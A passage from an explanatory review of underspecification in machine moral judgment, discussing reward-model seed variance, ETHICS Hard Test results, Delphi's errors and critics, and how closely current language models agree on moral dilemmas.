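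Much of the 82% agreement in the last row is probably agreement on the wrong answer. In McCoy and colleagues' experiment, average accuracy on the pairs where the shortcut fails was between 5% and 28%, depending on the category. When most copies answer "implied" to nearly every pair, they agree often without having learned much. A study of moral judgment predictors should therefore report which answers the copies agree on as well as how often.

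### Reward models

Sentence inference has correct answers that follow from grammar and meaning. Reward models, which score a chatbot's possible responses, resemble moral judgment predictors more closely because they also predict human opinion.

For *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pretrained T5, the model family behind Delphi, five times from scratch at each of three sizes. They fine-tuned each copy five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. The models scored summaries of Reddit posts, replies from a helpful assistant, and the factual faithfulness of news summaries. For each task, the 25 models of each size were about equally accurate on familiar data. At the largest size, accuracy averaged 71.4%, 69.2% and 91.3% on the three tasks, with standard deviations below one percentage point.

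Eisenstein and colleagues then had a language model write several new answers to the same prompt and found which one each reward model scored highest. With 16 answers per prompt, two reward models with different pretraining seeds gave their highest scores to different answers more than half the time. This held for both the Reddit summaries and the assistant's replies, at every model size. Reward models that shared a pretraining seed with the one used to select an answer also scored that answer higher than models with different pretraining seeds did.

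The disagreement grew when the researchers trained a language model to produce summaries that one reward model scored highly. The further they let it move from its original behaviour, the less the reward models agreed on how to rank its outputs.

Some of this disagreement is to be expected. Two random choices among 16 answers would match only one time in 16, and if the best few answers are nearly equal in quality, models that choose different ones barely disagree. Models with an accuracy of about 70% can also disagree often on familiar pairs. And a language model trained to maximise one reward model's scores tends to produce answers which that reward model scores wrongly, so its outputs are not a representative sample of new cases. The results still show that models trained on the same human preferences, with the same accuracy, can favour different answers, and that the pretraining seed contributes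 to the difference.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models from a two-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma, with identical data and settings. The ten models gave widely different scores to the same correct answer about who created Superman. Banerjee and colleagues attribute such variation partly to small preference datasets and partly to the randomness of short training runs.

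However, different scores for a single answer do not necessarily mean different preferences. The standard training method, like the one used for the utilitarian part of ETHICS, depends only on the difference between two scores. If one model scores every answer to the Superman question five points higher than another does, the two models still rank the answers identically. Eisenstein and colleagues added a penalty that keeps scores close to zero to prevent such shifts. Researchers who retrain a model on the utilitarian cases should therefore compare how the copies rank situations, not their raw scores.

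### The missing experiment on moral cases

No published study appears to have trained a moral judgment predictor with many random seeds and counted how often equally accurate copies disagree on new kinds of moral cases. Delphi's three variants scored nearly the same, but they differed in their training data or in the model they were fine-tuned from.

In *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several models repeatedly on the commonsense cases in ETHICS. They wanted to compare the networks' internal activity with brain scans of people making moral judgments. Their 18 runs of RoBERTa-large on ETHICS alone averaged 79.0%, and the best reached 91.8%. Three runs of a larger model, DeBERTa, averaged 64.1%, and the best reached 92.3%. Guessing gives 50%, so the model evidently learned almost nothing in some runs. A model that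 scores 92% will disagree with a failed one on many cases, but that disagreement is not evidence of underspecification.

Fine-tuning is known to produce some failed runs. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on a paraphrase task, and estimated that the standard deviation of true accuracy across runs was 0.21 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger. An experiment on moral cases would have to exclude failed runs or use a more stable training method.

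Researchers could run such an experiment without pretraining any models, because Sellam and colleagues' 25 BERT models and Eisenstein and colleagues' T5 models are public. Pretraining each BERT model took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's specialised chips, while fine-tuning takes far less computation. Researchers could fine-tune each of the 25 BERT models 20 times on the short commonsense cases in ETHICS, which would give 500 predictors.

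The researchers would next select predictors with roughly equal accuracy. Jordan shows that for two-way verdicts from well-calibrated networks, chance alone gives test scores a variance of about *e*/2*n*, where *e* is the error rate and *n* is the number of test cases. With an error rate of 10% and 2,000 cases, the standard deviation is half a percentage point, so predictors that score within about a point of each other may be equally good. The researchers should select predictors on one half of the test and confirm the match on the other half, so that they don't pick predictors that matched only by luck.

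The new cases should come in groups on which plausible rules give different verdicts. One group might contain 40 injuries that the injured person consented to, and another 40 comforting lies. Each case needs a familiar counterpart, such as the same injury without consent, to check that the predictors understand the wording. The researchers would have to search the training data for similar cases and ask perhaps 50 people to judge each new one. They could then separate the cases on which nearly everyone agrees from those that divide people, since disagreement between predictors on the latter may only reflect a vague concept.

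Each predictor would give its most probable verdict. The simplest result is the share of new cases on which two predictors disagree, compared with the share on ordinary cases, for pairs with the same pretraining seed and pairs with different ones. To find out whether the predictors have learned different rules, the researchers could adapt Jordan's method for subtracting chance:

σ² = *n*/(*n* − 1) × [*V* − (1/*n*²) Σ *v*ᵢ]

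Here *n* is the number of cases in a family, *V* is the variance across predictors in the share of those cases they condemn, and *v*ᵢ is the variance of their verdicts on case *i*. The sum gives the variation expected if a predictor's verdicts on different cases were independent.

Suppose 30% of the predictors condemn each of the 40 consensual injuries. If their verdicts on different cases were unrelated, the share of injuries each predictor condemns would average 30%, with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. If the actual standard deviation were 30 points, the formula would give a standard deviation of about 29 points for real differences between predictors. Some predictors would condemn most of the injuries and others hardly any, as expected if some had learned something like the harm rule and others something like the consent rule.

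If nearly all the predictors condemned surgery, they would share a defect, much as the BERT copies did with passive sentences. If nearly all accepted it, pretraining or the labelled data would have determined their judgments on that family of cases, at least for this pipeline.

### From BERT to much larger models

The BERT models in these experiments have at most 340 million parameters, and the largest models in Eisenstein and colleagues' 25-model sets have 3 billion. Current leading models are far larger, and pretraining one 25 times with only the seed changed would be prohibitively expensive, so any conclusion about them involves extrapolation.

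The exact figures almost certainly don't apply to current models. A current model can easily work out who visited whom, and copies that all give the right answer cannot diverge. More pretraining probably also settles more moral verdicts, such as the one on surgery, so fewer depend on the fine-tuning seed.

D'Amour and colleagues' experiments on image classifiers give some idea of how large this effect might be. They compared 50 ordinary classifiers with 30 larger ones pretrained on a much bigger collection of images. Pairs of ordinary classifiers disagreed on 24.5% of familiar photographs and 50.9% of photographs showing the same kinds of object in unusual settings. Pairs of larger classifiers disagreed on 9.4% and 25.3%. The larger classifiers therefore disagreed about half as often on the unusual photographs, but still more than two and a half times as often as on familiar ones. They all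 shared one pretrained network, so varying the pretraining seed too might have increased their disagreement.

Eisenstein and colleagues found no sign that size alone removes the effect of the pretraining seed. The gap between reward models that share a pretraining seed and those that don't persisted from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. That range is too narrow to predict the effect in models hundreds of times larger, but the result is more relevant to moral judgment than the results on grammar because it concerns human preferences.

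Extra knowledge makes copies agree most reliably when it supports one answer, as it does for grammar and probably for surgery. Its effect is harder to predict in the case of the son who lies to his dying mother. Copies trained on the same text might all learn the same balance of opinion and give the same verdict. But if opinion is almost evenly split, a small difference between copies could lead them to different verdicts.

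## Delphi and ETHICS models on cases unlike their training data

Without a seed experiment on moral cases, the best evidence comes from tests of finished predictors on difficult, reworded or outlandish cases. The predictors often got these wrong. One model's error shows only that this model generalised badly. It is evidence of underspecification only if another model with about the same held-out accuracy gets the case right. Few published tests include such a model.

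### The ETHICS Hard Test

The ETHICS scores given so far come from its ordinary test. Hendrycks and colleagues also built a Hard Test by adversarial filtering, which selects the cases that reference models predict least accurately. They trained two reference models, compressed versions of BERT and RoBERTa, on 80% of the candidate cases and recorded each model's loss on each of the other 20%. They did this five times with different splits, averaged the two models' losses for each case, and put the cases with the highest averages into the Hard Test. They wanted to remove cases that a model can solve from a superficial cue, such as a word that appears mostly in descriptions of bad behaviour.

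| Model | Commonsense, ordinary test | Commonsense, Hard Test | Utilitarianism, ordinary test | Utilitarianism, Hard Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Word averaging (ignores word order) | 62.9% | 44.0% | 67.9% | 42.6% |
| BERT-base | 86.5% | 48.7% | 73.4% | 44.9% |
| BERT-large | 88.5% | 51.1% | 74.6% | 49.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.4% | 63.4% | 79.5% | 62.9% |
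| ALBERT-xxlarge | 85.1% | 59.0% | 81.9% | 67.4% |
| GPT-3 with a few examples | 73.3% | 66.0% | 73.7% | 64.8% |

Every model did worse on the Hard Test, though by very different amounts. On commonsense cases, BERT-base's score fell 38 percentage points and GPT-3's fell 7. Some scores are below 50% because the filter selected cases that similar models get wrong.

The other three parts of ETHICS use a stricter scoring rule, which gives a model credit only if it judges every case in a group of related cases correctly. Under this rule, guessing scores about 6% on justice. ALBERT-xxlarge's justice score fell from 59.9% to 38.2%, and BERT-base's fell from 26.0% to 7.6%.

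The Hard Test cases are out-of-distribution only in a weak sense. The same people wrote them and the training cases, on the same everyday subjects, and both passed the same agreement check. The filter kept the Hard Test cases out of the training data and the ordinary test because they were difficult, regardless of subject. It probably also collected mislabelled cases, since a good model will appear to err badly wherever the label is wrong. So a low score on the Hard Test doesn't show that a model would fail on an unfamiliar moral question such as consensual injury.

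### Equal ordinary scores and unequal Hard Test scores

BERT-base and GPT-3 have the closest ordinary scores in the table, 73.4% and 73.7% on the utilitarian part, but GPT-3 leads by 19.9 points on the Hard Test. With 4,272 pairs of situations in that test, GPT-3 must have ranked at least 850 pairs correctly that BERT-base ranked wrongly. However, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-3 a handful of sample ratings and asked it to rate each new situation from 1 to 10, without fine-tuning it. Models with nearly the same ordinary score can therefore give very different verdicts, but these two did not come from a single training pipeline.

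BERT-base and ALBERT-xxlarge make a better pair because they went through the same fine-tuning on the commonsense cases and differed only in the pretrained network. BERT-base scored 1.4 points higher on the ordinary test, which could be chance, and 10.3 points lower on the Hard Test. A developer who chose between them by ordinary test score would therefore have picked the one that did worse on the hard cases. Of the 3,964 hard cases, ALBERT-xxlarge got at least 408 right that BERT-base got wrong. If the choice of pretrained network counts as part of the pipeline, this pair meets the condition for underspecification.

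These results support only limited conclusions. A compressed BERT helped to choose the hard cases, so the test partly targeted BERT's weaknesses, and one built from ALBERT's errors might have reversed the ranking. The 408 cases would exist either way, but they are less than 2% of the roughly 21,800 commonsense cases in ETHICS, whereas two models with these ordinary error rates could disagree on up to 28% of ordinary cases. Scattered mistakes that the filter then concentrated in the hard test would be enough to explain the 408 cases. Showing that the two networks had learned different rules would require evidence that they disagree on a recognisable kind of case, and Hendrycks and colleagues published no breakdown by kind of case. They also reported each network's best score over its runs, so a network's two figures may come from different runs.

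Mahadi, Safwan and colleagues (2025), in *Ethic-BERT*, fine-tuned BERT-base on ETHICS with different settings and again saw its accuracy collapse. On commonsense cases it scored 86.46% on the ordinary test, almost exactly the original figure, and 50.00% on the Hard Test. When given one hard case labelled wrong and one labelled acceptable, it assigned the higher probability of wrongness to the case labelled wrong about half the time, no better than chance. Two teams with different settings found nearly the same drop, so bad luck in one training run probably doesn't explain it. The training data, the pretrained network and the filter are more likely causes.

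The old and new models probably make some different mistakes despite their equal scores near 50%, because their text limits differed. Mahadi and colleagues cut each text off after 128 tokens (word fragments), while Hendrycks and colleagues allowed 512. About half the commonsense cases are stories of up to six paragraphs, so the newer model never received the end of many of them, yet it did as well as the older one on the ordinary test. The two models would presumably differ on stories where the decisive fact comes late, but neither team checked this.

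Mahadi and colleagues also report large gains over the original models on justice, virtue and deontology. The gains seem to come from a change in scoring, because they appear to have scored each verdict separately instead of scoring whole groups. In the virtue part, only one of the five traits listed for each scenario fits, so a model that always answered "no" would get 80% of single verdicts right, more than the 75.4% they report on the Hard Test.

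### Reworded cases

ETHICS models also produce strange verdicts on short, simple sentences. Hendrycks and colleagues tested BERT-base on a narrator who advised "Lauren" to get her ovaries sterilised to improve the gene pool. The model put the probability that this was clearly wrong at 55%. Changing the name to "Ruth" lowered the probability to 46%, which reversed the verdict. RoBERTa-large, trained on the utilitarian part of ETHICS, scored winning $100,000 above winning $101,101, and "Everyone on Earth died" above being in a severe car accident. The training pairs often compared variants of a single situation, so they contained little information about how a car accident compares with everyone's death.

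The models' confidence was a poor indicator of such trouble. Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether the models were less certain about Reddit stories that had split the voters than about clear-cut ones. When one story of each kind is picked at random, a useful model should be less certain about the contested one nearly every time. RoBERTa-large was less certain about it 69% of the time and ALBERT-xxlarge 56%, where guessing gives 50%.

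In *Despite “super-human” performance, current LLMs are unsuited for decisions about ethics*, Albrecht and colleagues (2022) tested whether these faults disappear in GPT-3 as its scores rise. The version available in 2022 got 92.5% of a set of commonsense cases from ETHICS right. They raised this to 94.5% by changing how they selected the solved examples in its input, which put it slightly above the 93.7% scored by experienced crowdworkers. GPT-3 still scored 80.3% when the examples carried random labels, so much of its performance cannot have come from the moral content of those labels.

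The researchers then reworded some scenarios so that harmless acts sounded bad and bad acts sounded harmless. According to *The state of LLM ethical decision-making*, a summary by Imbue, the AI company where they worked, this easily misled GPT-3 without really changing what a scenario meant. Larger models did not always do better, and in many cases they were more certain of the wrong answer than smaller ones.

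People made slightly more errors than GPT-3 on the original cases, but of a different kind. Albrecht and colleagues attributed 44% of the human errors to different assumptions about the situation, 12% to cultural differences, and 18% to wrong clicks and misreadings combined. They classed only about 10% as simply wrong. Imagining an unstated detail differently is hardly a moral mistake, so the human score probably understates how well people judge these cases.

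It is unclear whether this shows underspecification. GPT-3 and the crowdworkers were about equally accurate, but people would presumably see through most of the rewordings, so the ordinary score is a poor guide to how well a person or model will judge a reworded case. However, a training pipeline could not have produced the crowdworkers, so the comparison doesn't show whether a second model with GPT-3's score would have judged the same rewordings correctly. The researchers also searched for wordings that GPT-3 misjudges, so their examples show that such wordings exist but not how common they are.

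In an update to *The state of LLM ethical decision-making*, Albrecht, Kitanidis and colleagues gave the reworded scenarios to a later model, GPT-4, which got most of them right. One of its errors was failing to infer that poking someone an inch to the right of the bridge of the nose means poking them in the eye. GPT-4 was a more capable model from a different pipeline, so its success shows progress but is not evidence of what else GPT-3's training could have produced.

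In *Some issues in predictive ethics modeling*, a 2024 course project, Fitzgerald altered cases from Moral Stories, one of Delphi's sources, in ways that should change the verdict. Classifiers trained on the original dataset were substantially less accurate on the altered cases.

### Delphi in its developers' test and in public

Delphi's developers, Jiang and colleagues, tested it on new combinations of familiar things by writing 259 situations that add context to simple actions. For example, "ignoring a phone call" became ignoring the boss's call during working hours, or ignoring a friend after a fight. They compared how the added context changed Delphi's verdicts with how it changed people's. The verdicts moved in the same direction in 100% of cases, but agreement fell to 74.5% when the size of the change also had to match.

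The gap between the two figures matters because a model can match people perfectly on direction and still give a fair number of wrong verdicts. If a detail shifts people's judgment from "good" to "bad" but shifts Delphi's only from "good" to "discretionary", Delphi's judgment has moved in the right direction but still permits something that people condemn.

Still, the result is good evidence that Delphi does more than react to single words. It labels throwing a ball as okay, throwing a metal ball as dangerous and throwing a meatball as rude. On the 259 situations, it was 16.1 points more accurate than GPT-3. However, the situations had a familiar form, because the developers had filled the Norm Bank with actions in context. When they tested how much this helped, a model trained on a mixture of simple and composed examples reached 89.7% accuracy, against 87.1% for one trained only on simple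 examples, even though the mixture was one-seventh the size of the simple set.

When the developers put Delphi online in October 2021, visitors tried much stranger combinations. Delphi approved the theft of a "really awesome" giraffe. It also misjudged "performing genocide if it creates jobs", an error that Jiang and colleagues say people rarely make. In both cases an attractive detail outweighed a serious wrong. But Delphi condemns killing a bear to please a child, so it is not simply adding up pleasant and unpleasant words. It plausibly got the genocide case wrong because the Norm Bank has few examples of monstrous acts that bring some benefit. A model that has learned to excuse any harm if the benefit sounds good enough may do as well on questions about phone calls and lawnmowers as one that has learned that nothing excuses genocide.

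Other errors come from a cultural gap in the data. Delphi correctly labels greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek as normal in France and rude in Vietnam. But it also labels eating with the left hand as normal in India and Sri Lanka, where many people find it unclean and offensive. Annotators in the United States would seldom have written about this practice. Almost any model trained on the Norm Bank might make the same mistake, unless it had learned the norm from its pretraining text.

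No comparison identifies the cause of any of these errors. The closest is between Delphi and Delphi+, but Delphi+ was trained on extra data, which is an obvious reason why it makes fewer errors about human rights. Someone would have to retrain Delphi several times on the unchanged Norm Bank, and test each copy with questions about genocide and jobs, to find out whether the original pipeline could have produced a better model.

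### Does Delphi hold consistent principles?

Lists of odd verdicts can mislead, because people who enjoy exposing a model's mistakes don't post its sensible answers. Psychologists' questionnaires offer a more systematic test. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır adapted three of them for Delphi in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022). The first measures how much weight a person gives to autonomy, community and divinity (religious and purity norms). The second covers the five "moral foundations" of care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The third measures two parts of utilitarian thinking, which are impartial beneficence (the view that everyone's welfare counts equally) and instrumental harm (the view that harming someone can be justified for a greater good).

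People answer moral questionnaires on a scale, but Delphi outputs only three categories, so Fraser and colleagues turned each statement into several and added up the answers. For "an action is right if it is socially accepted", they wrote ten versions, some about whether such an action could be right or wrong and others about whether social acceptance is relevant at all. The moral foundations questionnaire needed a further change because Delphi agreed with every statement of opinion in it and rejected nearly every direct negation. The researchers had to add mild disagreements, such as "Sometimes I am not proud of my country's history", to get any differences between the foundations.

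Delphi scored highest on autonomy, and higher on care and fairness than on the other moral foundations. It agreed with every scenario that expressed impartial beneficence and with none that justified instrumental harm. Fraser and colleagues note that young, educated, liberal Americans tend to answer similarly, as expected from what is known about the annotators. They conclude that Delphi has learned "a surprisingly consistent ethical framework", with some exceptions.

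The exceptions are fairly serious. The researchers used the questionnaire results to predict Delphi's verdicts on short stories from psychological studies, which tests whether a model that endorses a principle also applies it. The predictions were mostly right for stories about sacrificing one person to save others. Delphi rejected eight such sacrifices, as well as pushing a large man off a footbridge to stop a runaway streetcar, but it approved of pulling a switch that would kill one worker instead of five.

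The prediction failed completely for acts that are disgusting but harm nobody, such as a family eating its dog after a car has killed it. People who put autonomy first tend not to condemn these acts, but Delphi gave all five a negative verdict. It did the same for 11 of 16 harmless breaches of convention, including putting ketchup on a Caesar salad. Human respondents had rated such breaches 0.2 on average on a wrongness scale from 0 to 4. The labels may explain part of this mismatch, since Delphi's negative category covers rude or gross acts as well as immoral ones.

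Delphi also contradicted itself within the questionnaires. It disagreed that an action "can never be wrong" if it conforms to society's traditions, but it also disagreed that such an action "may be wrong". Religious tradition scored 3.5 out of 10 as a justification, while agreement with scripture scored 10. Averaging over ten versions of a statement hides contradictions like these. Individual verdicts can be erratic even when the totals look consistent, so it seems fairer to call Delphi consistent on average than simply consistent.

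Inconsistency is not always a fault in a model that predicts popular opinion. Many people approve of pulling the switch but object to pushing the man, so the model should output both verdicts, even if they are hard to reconcile under a single principle. Delphi's salad verdicts are a fault because they differ from the judgments of the people it is supposed to predict.

Fraser and colleagues tested one model, so their results cannot show whether an equally accurate one would have answered differently. They do mention that Delphi's output for "aborting a baby" changed from "It's murder" in an early version of the demonstration to "It's acceptable" in version 1.0.4. However, the developers had deliberately updated the system after public criticism, and Fraser and colleagues give no accuracy figures for the two versions. Americans are also divided on abortion. In a 2021 poll, 59% said it should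 be legal in all or most cases and 39% said it should be illegal. The reversal shows how easily a contested verdict can change, but not whether equally accurate models would give different answers.

### The objections of Talat and colleagues, and the replies

Some critics think that better generalisation would not resolve their objections to systems like Delphi. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, call such systems "unsafe at any accuracy". Only some of their objections depend on how a model behaves on cases unlike its training data.

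Of Talat and colleagues' objections, the one about data is closest to underspecification. Training on labelled cases makes sense only if the cases represent all the situations that call for moral judgment, and they doubt that anyone could say what a representative sample would be. A model with a good held-out score can at best reproduce the opinions its labellers held when they labelled the cases. They add that a line of text describing a situation can be ambiguous and leaves out context that may change the verdict. In one experiment they cite, people resolved moral dilemmas differently in virtual reality than on paper.

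Talat and colleagues also point out that many judgments in the Norm Bank are not moral. Delphi outputs "it's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is unwise but wrongs nobody. It outputs "you shouldn't" both for drinking coffee while pregnant and for drinking coffee as a Mormon, although one is medical advice and the other a religious rule. In the 2025 version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues defend an inclusive approach, citing work in moral psychology according to which there is no coherent line between moral norms and social conventions. This argument supports including judgments about conventions, such as ketchup on a salad, but is less applicable to the soy milk case, where the advice rests on no social norm.

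Another objection, from Talat and colleagues, is that averaging moral opinions is not like averaging guesses of an ox's weight. The average guess is close to the truth because the ox has a weight that anyone can check. Majorities have supported slavery, and prejudice against Roma people remains widespread in parts of Europe. Moral views improve through argument and dissent, and averaging past opinions involves neither. Jiang and colleagues accept much of this. They acknowledge that crowds share prejudices, follow the later Rawls in wanting principles to correct them, and tried a version of Delphi with explicit rules, in effect conceding that labelled cases alone are not enough.

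The two sides disagree more sharply about whether Delphi is descriptive. Talat and colleagues argue that a system that outputs "it's wrong" ranks actions as better or worse, and therefore prescribes, whatever its designers intend. Jiang and colleagues answer that they publish the judgments without endorsing them and that Delphi is not ready to guide anyone's decisions. Forecasting a verdict is different from giving one, but the difference depends on how the output is used. Jiang and colleagues also report that Delphi has steered software agents away from harmful actions in a text-based game, and they used it to choose more ethical sentences for stories. In those uses its output works as a prescription, so an unpredictable verdict on an unfamiliar case can change which action or sentence is chosen.

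Talat and colleagues' last worry is accountability. A crowdworker can defend or withdraw a judgment, but a model that recombines thousands of such judgments cannot, and no particular person is accountable for its verdict on a new case. The 2025 paper does not really answer this objection and leaves the question of machine advice to theorists and society at large. The objection would apply even if all equally accurate models agreed on every case, but underspecification makes it stronger because some verdicts may then depend on chance details of training that neither the annotators nor the developers chose.

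Jiang and colleagues cite Talat and colleagues by name only once, for the view that moral disagreement runs so deep that teaching morality to machines is "a fool's errand". They reply that research in law, anthropology, psychology and philosophy has found important similarities between people's moral systems, so a model has a good deal of consensus to learn from. This is a fair answer to the claim that there is nothing to predict, but consensus is easiest to find on the kinds of cases that fill the Norm Bank. Agreement that stealing is wrong does not determine what a model will output for an unusual input, such as a mention of an awesome giraffe.

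## Where current language models agree and disagree in their moral verdicts

Delphi and the ETHICS classifiers were trained only to predict moral judgments. People now get most of their machine moral verdicts from general-purpose language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which learn from a vast body of text and are then trained further to be helpful and safe. A researcher who gives such a model a moral case and compares its answer with people's is using it as a moral judgment predictor. Most tests of Delphi had no second model of similar accuracy to compare it with, but these models are close enough in accuracy to be compared with one another. They agree on most clear cases and disagree on some contested ones. It is harder to tell how much of this pattern is due to underspecification.

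### Clear cases

In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) gave six OpenAI models 100 cases from each of three datasets.

| Model | Moral Stories | ETHICS (commonsense) | Social Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 76% | 31% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 67% | 31% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 82% | 30% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 81% | 32% |
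| o3-mini | 100% | 81% | 31% |
| o4-mini | 100% | 84% | 31% |

The paired actions in Moral Stories are easy to tell apart. For example, a father who wants a safer yard installs either cameras or an electric fence that shocks his child. With six perfect scores on those 100 cases, the models agreed on every one. In a larger run with 400 cases, GPT-5 scored 98.8%, Meta's Llama 3.3 74.8% and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 49.9%. Qwen's score is about what guessing would give, which is so low for a large model on such easy cases that the answer format or the scoring may explain it.

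On ETHICS, most of the errors were clear verdicts that contradicted the label. The rest were hedges such as "morally questionable", or forum abbreviations that the keyword scoring could not parse. Accuracy alone does not show how often two models agree. GPT-5 and o3-mini scored 82% and 81%, so they could have differed on as few as 1 of the 100 cases or as many as 37. Huang and colleagues do not publish a case-by-case comparison.

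The scores of about 30% on Social Chemistry mostly reflect the labelling scheme. The dataset has five labels, from "very bad" to "very good", and only an exact match counts, so a model that answers "bad" where the label is "very bad" is marked wrong. Huang and colleagues' published prompt has the model complete the sentence "The action is morally..." but doesn't list the five labels. All six models scored within two points of one another, although their ETHICS scores were up to 17 points apart, which suggests a common cause outside the models. In the larger run, with a revised prompt and a new sample, GPT-5 scored 51.9% on the same five-label scale.

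In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) measured agreement between models directly. They selected 500 ETHICS cases that seemed to require moral judgment rather than factual knowledge or word-matching, and had three people relabel each one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority label on 88.9%, 88.7% and 88.3% of cases. Pairs of models agreed on 91.2% of cases on average, slightly more often than pairs of annotators did.

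The models therefore share many of their departures from human opinion. With error rates of about 11.4%, two models could disagree on up to 22.7% of the cases, but they disagreed on only 8.8%. Every case has two possible verdicts, so both models must have departed from the human majority on about 7% of cases, or roughly three in five of each model's departures. In one such case, someone who had sold a customer a good truck claimed to deserve favourable publicity from him in return. All three annotators found this reasonable, and all three leading models rejected it. Machidon and colleagues suggest that people see this as ordinary give and take, whereas the models accept such claims only when there is a more formal entitlement. Some of the shared departures are probably due to chance in a three-person vote, and the annotators all came from Central Europe.

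The models also gave similar reasons. In one case, someone who ought to pay cash at a toll booth offers the excuse "No because I stole this car." All three annotators and every model rejected the excuse, but two of the annotators considered it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model classified it as morally wrong. When annotators and models selected the principles behind a commonsense verdict, the overlap between leading models averaged 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.42 between annotators and 0.35 between annotators and models. A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict. But if they at least partly reflect how the models reach verdicts, several models could depart from human opinion in the same way in new cases where their reasons and people's reasons support different verdicts.

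### MoralChoice

The first large comparison of this kind is now mainly of historical interest. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, gave a survey called MoralChoice to 28 models. It has 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, and 680 high-ambiguity ones, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother end her life. Each scenario offers two actions. Scherrer and colleagues put it to the models in six forms (three wordings, each with the actions in both orders), sampled five or ten answers per form, and averaged the results:

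*p*(*a* | *x*) = (1/6) Σ *p*(*a* | *z*(*x*))

Here *x* is the scenario, *a* is one of the actions, and the sum runs over the six forms *z*. A value near 1 or 0 means the model firmly prefers one action, and 0.5 means it has no overall preference.

In low-ambiguity scenarios, most models favoured the commonsense action, and the least certain models were among the smallest. But at least seven of the 28 models strongly preferred faking a foul in basketball to playing fairly, and at least seven would take a shortcut in a marathon.

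On high-ambiguity scenarios, most models were undecided rather than opposed to one another. A model can average near 0.5 across question forms because it is uncertain on every form or because it confidently gives opposite answers to different forms. Scherrer and colleagues distinguished these cases by also measuring each model's consistency across forms. But they entered 0.5 whenever a model gave no valid answer to a form, so a refusal counted as indecision.

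A minority of models had clear preferences even in the ambiguous scenarios, typically choosing one action about 80% of the time. Four of them (GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Google's PaLM 2) preferred much the same actions, with a correlation of at least 0.75 between any two. They would refuse to help the mother die, for example, and would continue a revolution against an oppressive regime despite the deaths it would cause. Their preferences correlated only weakly, at most 0.28, with those of a second group of mostly open-source models.

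Scherrer and colleagues suspect that safety training explains the split. The companies behind the four models had mostly trained them on human preferences, while the open-source models in the second group had been trained only on collections of academic tasks. If so, the agreement among the four came more from companies making similar choices than from the scenarios themselves. Scherrer and colleagues also used OpenAI models to help write the scenarios, so the survey may have suited some models better than others.

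### Step-by-step reasoning and the 21 disputed scenarios

Current models can reason through a problem before answering, and users can often switch this reasoning on or off. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5 on 100 scenarios, with reasoning on and off. Each model answered three times, and the majority answer counted as its verdict.

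Madur measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the observed share of model pairs that disagree, and *D*ₑ is the share expected if the same verdicts were assigned at random. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement. Over all 100 scenarios, alpha was 0.78 without reasoning and 0.79 with reasoning. Without reasoning, all five models gave the same verdict on 79 scenarios, and alpha on the other 21 was 0.08.

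That last figure is near chance level largely because of how Madur chose the 21 scenarios, which are the ones on which at least one model dissented. With five models and two verdicts, a disputed scenario must split four to one, in which case 4 of the 10 pairs of models disagree, or three to two, in which case 6 do. *D*ₒ is therefore at least 0.4, while *D*ₑ can hardly exceed 0.5, so alpha on such scenarios can't be higher than about 0.21. Madur acknowledges that this selection explains part of the contrast with the other 79 scenarios.

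On the disputed scenarios, an average of 5.4 out of 10 pairs of models agreed, which implies that one model disagreed with the other four in about fifteen scenarios and the models split three to two in about six. These disagreements were mostly stable differences between models, since each model's verdict varied between repetitions on at most 7 of the 100 scenarios.

With reasoning switched on, the average rose from 5.4 to 6.7 agreeing pairs and alpha from 0.08 to 0.23. The 95% interval for the change in alpha runs from −0.05 to 0.36, so there may have been no improvement. Some rise is also likely without reasoning, because scenarios picked for disagreement in one round tend to show less of it in another. Repeating the 21 scenarios without reasoning would show how much. Conversely, four of the 79 unanimous scenarios gained a dissenter when the models reasoned. The average amount of reasoning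 ranged from 33 tokens per answer for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen.

Across all 100 scenarios, pairs of models agreed about 90% of the time on average, close to the 91% in Machidon and colleagues' comparison. Such totals depend heavily on the mix of cases. On dilemmas from Reddit, pairs of models agree only 63% to 77% of the time. Madur wrote the scenarios without collecting human verdicts on them. But the ones on which models disagreed include pushing a man off a footbridge to save others, torturing a terrorist to find a bomb, harmless taboo violations and editing the genes of embryos. People are divided on these too, so disagreement on them doesn't show that any model has missed a boundary that people recognise. Agreement on the classic cases is also weak evidence. All five models judge it permissible to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one worker instead of five, but their training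 data surely included philosophy textbooks that discuss this case.

### Comparisons of ten models

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports similar results for a larger panel. Ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google ranked 18 dilemmas in broadly the same order, and when one model differed from the others, it did so consistently across different forms of the question. The differences are therefore systematic, as D'Amour and colleagues required, but the ten models were not retrained copies of one another.

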